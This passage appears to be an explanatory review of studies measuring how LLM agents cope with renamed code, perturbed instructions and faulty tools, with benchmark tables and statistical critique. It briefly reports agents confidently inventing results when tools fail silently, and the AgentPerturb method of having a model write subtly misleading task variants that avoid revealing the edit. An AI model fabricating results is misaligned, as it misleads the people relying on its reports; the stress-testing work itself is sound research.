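| What the agent relies on | Mahmud and colleagues' rewriting | Renaming everything | New problems from the same projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of the published fix | little or no drop | drop, unless it can translate the fix | large drop |
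| Familiarity with the project's names | little or no drop | large drop | little or no drop |
| Tidy, conventional code | drop | little or no drop | little or no drop |

Performance could also drop after renaming because the new names are worse. "Ledger" is a poor description of a database query, and it might confuse even an agent that had never seen the project. To test this, Chen and colleagues applied all their changes to 110 problems that had arisen after the release of GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the changes. They conclude that the changes themselves don't make the tasks harder.

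The equal scores are weaker evidence than they look, because chance could easily hide a drop like the one on SWE-bench Verified. The changes removed 24% of this model's successes there, and 24% of 19 is only four or five problems. The team also tested only one model.

The amount of work the model did is better evidence for their conclusion. On SWE-bench Verified, the changes increased the number of actions it took by 76% and the amount of text it read by 255%. On the new problems, the increases were only 8% and 22%. If the new names were simply confusing, the increases should have been similar on both sets of problems. Among the new problems, the extra work was greatest in long-established, widely used projects, where the model had probably seen the original names many times in training.

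## Office agents given missing, redundant or wrong information

An agent doing office work depends on what people tell it and on what documents say, and some of that information may be missing, irrelevant or false. *AgentPerturb* (Xu et al., October 2026) altered this information piece by piece in two existing benchmarks. APEX-Agents has tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, and gives partial credit. Toolathlon has long tasks that span several software applications, and grades each one as pass or fail.

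### Twelve families

An agent in these tasks has four sources of information: the user's request, written procedures, context carried over from earlier conversations, and descriptions of the available tools. The team altered each source in three ways, which makes 12 perturbation families. These examples all come from one coding task:

| Source | Missing | Redundant | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
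| User's request | Leave out how long to keep stored data | Add an earlier, unrelated request | Name the wrong version of the project |
| Procedures | Omit a required approval | Keep an obsolete review process beside the current one | Say "merge before test" instead of "test before merge" |
| Earlier context | Drop the error report needed for the diagnosis | Add discussion of another project | Attribute a setting to the wrong part of the program |
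| Tool descriptions | Hide a required input | List the same tool under several names | Misspell a tool's name |

A language model wrote the variants. It was instructed to write text, in the original author's style, that a careless agent would follow and a careful one would question. To make a request redundant, the model could add at least 300 words of plausible background, repeat the main requirement or digress about unrelated work. To make a tool list redundant, it added three to six tools that don't exist or nearly duplicate real ones. It was also told to avoid words such as "fake" and "benchmark", and phrases such as "double-check", that might reveal the edit. A second model then checked each variant, as described in the opening section.

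Most of the "incorrect" edits are spelling mistakes, wrong capital letters or slightly wrong tool names, which are milder than the examples. This is because the prompt allowed the writer to misspell a number or a name but not to replace it with a different one, and the checker had to reject any edit that made another answer correct. Some edits are more serious, such as a note that directs the agent to the wrong document.

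APEX-Agents has no earlier conversations, so the writer had to invent one before altering it. If the clean runs had no such conversation, these families measure the combined effect of adding a conversation and of the flaw in it.

### What ten models lost

Each model attempted 25 tasks per benchmark in their original form and then all 12 variants of each, once apiece. That makes 25 clean and 300 perturbed runs per benchmark. The table also gives each model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure of capability. "Loss" is relative degradation:

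| Model | Index | APEX-Agents: clean → perturbed | Loss (%) | Toolathlon: clean → perturbed | Loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 81.0 → 68.2 | 15.8 | 32.0 → 28.3 | 11.6 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 61 | 85.5 → 80.6 | 5.7 | 34.0 → 29.7 | 12.6 |
| Kimi-K3 | 60 | 40.0 → 39.0 | 2.5 | 32.0 → 23.0 | 28.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 58 | 64.0 → 36.4 | 43.1 | 12.0 → 7.1 | 40.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 84.0 → 80.3 | 4.4 | 32.0 → 24.1 | 24.7 |
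| GLM-5.2 | 53 | 72.0 → 52.3 | 27.4 | 16.0 → 7.1 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52 | 88.0 → 47.0 | 46.6 | 28.0 → 21.4 | 23.6 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 45 | 68.0 → 58.4 | 14.1 | 24.0 → 16.4 | 31.7 |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 42 | 64.0 → 54.1 | 15.5 | 16.0 → 8.3 | 48.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | 41 | 56.0 → 33.3 | 40.5 | 24.0 → 18.7 | 22.1 |

The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents (a relative drop of 21.8%) and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon (26.4%). All twenty scores fell, which is very unlikely to happen by chance alone.

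Models with equal clean scores again differed widely in how much they lost. Besides the pair that tied at 64.0 on APEX-Agents, three models tied at 32.0 on Toolathlon and then lost 11.6%, 24.7% and 28.1%. A model's rank by loss on one benchmark was also a poor predictor of its rank on the other. Kimi-K3 had the smallest loss on APEX-Agents but was in the middle on Toolathlon. However, its clean score of 40.0 on APEX-Agents is oddly low, since the older Kimi-K2.6 scored 68.0. If something such as the 30-minute time limit was already making it fail tasks, the perturbations had fewer successes left to remove.

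The small number of tasks makes individual comparisons unreliable. If a model's success on ten of the 25 tasks were a coin toss, its clean score would vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 6.3 points. Repeating the perturbed tasks 12 times does not reduce this variation, because all 12 families share the same clean run. On Toolathlon, a clean score of 12.0 means three solved tasks. Of Toolathlon's 79 tasks, Xu and colleagues kept only those for which every run finished within their computing budget. All the runs used one scaffold, and the coding tests showed that results can depend heavily on the scaffold.

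### When the agent has to ask

A drop in a "missing" family needs to be interpreted differently from a drop in the others, because an agent with all the skills for the job can still fail by not asking the user. The missing item may be somewhere in the files, but if it isn't, the agent can succeed only by asking.

On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request hurt performance far more than any other change. Much of that loss probably occurred because the agents didn't ask for clarification, rather than because they couldn't use the software. On APEX-Agents, the losses were spread more evenly across the changes, and altered procedures and redundant text did the most harm. The figures for individual families of changes come from only five of the ten models.

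One failed run shows both ways out of such a task going unused. The agent had to calculate how much value an acquisition would add to the buyer. Investors often value a company at a multiple of its yearly earnings. The market valued the buyer at 17.1 times its earnings, the price of the target was 4.5 times its earnings, and the target earned $466 million. Once the buyer owns those earnings, the market should value them at the higher multiple, so the gain is

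(17.1 − 4.5) × 466 = $5,871.6 million.

The edit deleted the figure 17.1 from notes of an earlier conversation, but it still appeared twice in a slide deck that the agent could open. The request also mentioned the buyer's multiple, but the agent dismissed the mention as irrelevant. It searched the deck only for the earnings, did not ask for the missing figure, and answered 4.5 × 466 = $2,097 million, which is the purchase price. In the clean run, the same model did the calculation correctly.

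### Expensive successes and unnoticed errors

Success rates don't show how many extra tokens an agent uses to recover. Xu and colleagues measured this for Hunyuan-3-High. Its successful runs used 73% more tokens on average after perturbation, and it achieved 44% fewer successes per million tokens. The median number of tokens per success hardly changed, so a few very long runs caused the increase. In some of these, the agent looped. A company that budgets for the typical run would therefore underestimate its total spending.

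The team also read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a changed task after solving the original. In 27, the agent never remarked that any value or conclusion might be wrong, and in two it expressed a passing doubt. In the remaining run, it identified a problem, concluded that it couldn't finish and stopped without asking anyone. The agent didn't suspect in any of the 30 runs that someone had altered its instructions or documents. The most common first mistake, in 13 runs, was to accept a corrupted value and carry it into the final answer.

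The audit covers only failures, so it can't show how often the agent noticed a problem and recovered. It may also cover only a fraction of the failures. Xu and colleagues describe the 30 audited failures as all such cases for this model, ten of them from APEX-Agents. But a fall from 88.0 to 47.0 over 300 runs equals the loss of about 123 complete successes. The rest of that loss must have come from lost partial credit or from runs outside the audit.

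### Agents that survived broken tools

Rabanser and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 research questions that require browsing the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and the team used only the 26 tasks that an earlier audit had found free of errors. Most models kept nearly all their accuracy when tools failed or when the format of the tools and data changed. Their accuracy varied much more when the team reworded the instructions.

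The tool faults were easier than they sound. A program intercepted 20% of tool calls and selected a fault. In the published pseudocode, that same program then tried the call again up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of letting it through. The agent saw a fault only if all three attempts failed, so the share of calls that returned one was

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021, or about 2%.

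Nine in ten of the selected faults were also explicit errors, such as a timeout or a server failure message. Repeating the call would almost always work.

The format changes kept the necessary information visible. A flight's departure time might change from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM", or a label from "flight_number" to "flightNumber". Renaming can do more harm to an agent trained heavily on the old names, as the tests of renamed commands showed.

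GPT-4o reworded each task's instructions in five ways, in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Most leading models did almost as well on the reworded τ-bench tasks, but several did much worse on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's airline system permits only a few sensible actions, so a slight misreading does little harm, whereas on the open web it can lead an agent to search for the wrong thing.

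Faulty rewording may explain some of the loss. The team discarded very short outputs and stray formatting, but its protocol includes no check that each version kept its meaning. One of its examples asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version asks for the population of Paris, which removes a step the agent was supposed to work out. Rewording that drops a detail could also make a question harder, and GAIA accepts only answers that match the official one almost exactly.

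### Errors the agent can see

The two studies conflict less once we compare what the agent could observe. The agent sees an error message after a timeout, but a false tool description produces none because the tool still runs.

*AgentPerturb* has a small comparison of this kind, again with Hunyuan-3-High. Replacing a tool's description (in one case, with a claim that a text-file reader could open only certain types) lowered success by 21.1 points, while removing a tool lowered it by 5.3. But each kind of edit had only 19 cases, so these drops amount to four lost tasks and one. If both kinds were equally harmful, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in three.

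Larger experiments support the same explanation. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) defines a silent failure as a tool response that looks successful but doesn't answer the request. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials, but they treated a plausible wrong value as a problem in only 58.8%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the tool had worked, so some of the 58.8% was probably general suspicion rather than detection.

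Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, separated whether a fault is visible from whether it lasts. They built 400 tasks from 270 simulated tools, and chose in advance which step would go wrong. The tool either returned an error or returned well-formed but wrong data, such as a negative number of items in stock. Some faults disappeared when the agent called the tool again. Others were permanent, so the agent had to find another tool or, where none existed, stop properly. The team ran every model with its usual prompt and with one that warned of possible failures. These are success rates in percent:

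| Model and prompt | No fault | Error, temporary | Error, permanent | Wrong data, temporary | Wrong data, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, usual | 77.0 | 49.0 | 27.0 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, warned | 76.3 | 75.5 | 39.5 | 27.8 | 25.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, usual | 71.3 | 59.8 | 30.0 | 6.8 | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, warned | 68.8 | 65.3 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 34.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7, usual | 56.5 | 36.5 | 22.8 | 9.5 | 7.3 |
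| MiniMax-M2.7, warned | 55.5 | 44.3 | 25.3 | 9.3 | 9.0 |

With the usual prompt, wrong data reduced success far more than an error message did, even when a second call would have returned the right data. Adding a warning to the prompt raised Gemini's success with temporary wrong data from 6.8% to 43.3%, but slightly lowered its score when there were no faults. Gemini could evidently handle many of these faults but didn't normally look for them. The warning didn't help MiniMax-M2.7 in the same condition, so its failures may have another cause.

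Agents can also report false results when a tool fails silently. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), agents confidently invented a result in 6% to 26% of runs with a fault. The figure reached 38% when the tool returned partial data, while agents that were denied access usually admitted failure.

### Why a visible error isn't always enough

An agent may still fail to adapt to a change even when it is told about it. *StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built ten websites and altered some buttons so that they needed a double click. Eight models passed an average of about 54% of the checkpoints in the original tasks, 26.2% with the new rule, and 31.3% with the new rule and an on-screen notice explaining it. People passed every checkpoint in both versions. The agents' runs grew much longer under the new rule, averaging more than 90 steps for several models, so the 100-step limit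 may have ended some runs too early.

The explanation fits the results of *AgentNoiseBench* less well. Unreliable tools did more harm there than confusing users, which Wang and colleagues attribute to agents often being able to guess what a vague customer means but not what a database contains. Among the user faults, contradictory requests did the most harm and ambiguous ones did little. Among the tool faults, failed calls did the most harm, even though they are visible errors, and incomplete and redundant responses did less.

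The likely reason is that an agent that notices a fault must still find a way around it. In Zhu and colleagues' results, permanent errors did much more damage than temporary ones, although both were equally visible. In Rabanser and colleagues' tests, the faults nearly always vanished on a second attempt. A failed call will do more harm than a reply with some irrelevant text if the agent can't get the missing data elsewhere. To predict the damage, a tester has to know whether the agent can see the fault and whether it has another way to get what it needs.

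### Does robustness follow from capability?

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* that models become robust on a task as they master it, because a question that is truly easy for a model stays easy however someone phrases it. They conclude that researchers could spend less effort measuring robustness separately, as these tests do.

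They tested nine open models on 100 examples from each of six datasets, ranging from judging whether a film review is positive to graduate-level science questions. Every example appeared in 24 versions, which combined two phrasings, two or four solved examples, two temperature settings, and three kinds of formatting (unchanged, spaces replaced by another character, or random characters added at both ends). A model counted as robust on an example if all 24 answers agreed:

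robustness = examples with 24 identical answers / all examples.

Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness across models and datasets. On the film reviews, accuracy was 95% to 97% and robustness was 81% to 94%. The team compared the robustness scores with a baseline in which each of the 24 answers has the same independent chance p of being right. The chance that all 24 are right is then p²⁴, which is about 48% when p is 0.97. Every model did much better than its baseline.

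Beating that baseline is not very impressive, because it is calculated as if the 24 answers to a question were independent, when some questions are easier than others. A model that always solved 90 of 100 questions and always gave the same wrong answer to each of the other ten would have an accuracy of 90%, a baseline of 8% and a robustness of 100%.

This example also shows a weakness in the measure, which can give a high score for consistent mistakes. The team cites an older benchmark of questions about tables, where robustness and performance had a correlation of 0.91 across datasets. On one of those datasets, a small Llama model had the lowest accuracy of 14 models (4%) but the highest robustness score (63%), because it nearly always failed.

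Two of the nine models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, are also an exception. They scored within a point of each other on a set of yes-or-no questions, but their robustness was 78% and 56%, respectively.

The study found that models give steadier answers on tasks they do well, under changes that are harmless on average. This is a finding about consistency rather than a drop in accuracy. Each kind of change explained at most about 0.5% of the variation in scores, so average accuracy barely moved. Individual answers changed in both directions, and these changes largely cancelled out. The researchers exclude tool use and changes of meaning from their conclusions.

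Xu and colleagues tested whether more capable models are more robust to changes that do lower performance. The three models with the highest index scores lost less than half as much, on average, as the other seven, but the overall relationship was weak and not statistically significant on either benchmark. The rank correlations calculated from the table above are about 0.30 for APEX-Agents and 0.36 for Toolathlon. With ten models, a correlation must reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

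Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' claim concerns success at the particular task, so the clean score on the same benchmark is a better comparison than the index. It gives a rank correlation of 0.77 for Toolathlon, which supports their claim, and −0.13 for APEX-Agents, which doesn't. In Wang and colleagues' results for 25 model configurations on τ²-Bench, a higher clean score went with a smaller relative loss from tool noise, with a correlation of about 0.5.

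Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability and robustness are not closely related, and that models which reason at length often treat noise as a meaningful clue and build an argument on it. Their τ²-Bench results with noisy tools look more favorable to reasoning. Of the eight models they tested both with and without reasoning, six lost a smaller share of their successes to the noise when reasoning was on.

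Other evidence suggests that robustness improves with capability, but more slowly. Zhu and colleagues estimate that tolerance of faults grows 3.66 times more slowly with model size than ordinary task performance does. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) reports that weaker models sometimes beat stronger ones in a grid game with unreliable observations and changing rules. Each condition had only 50 games, so those reversals could be due to chance.

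Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that never failed would be robust, but point out that no current model is close to that on realistic tasks, and that developers keep writing harder tasks. As long as models still fail, two of them can succeed equally often but fail in very different ways. DeepSeek's V4-Flash and V4-Pro are one point apart on the capability index, and V4-Flash scored slightly higher on the original APEX-Agents tasks. Someone choosing between them by their APEX-Agents scores would have picked V4-Flash, which lost more than ten times as large a share of its score as V4-Pro when the information was flawed.
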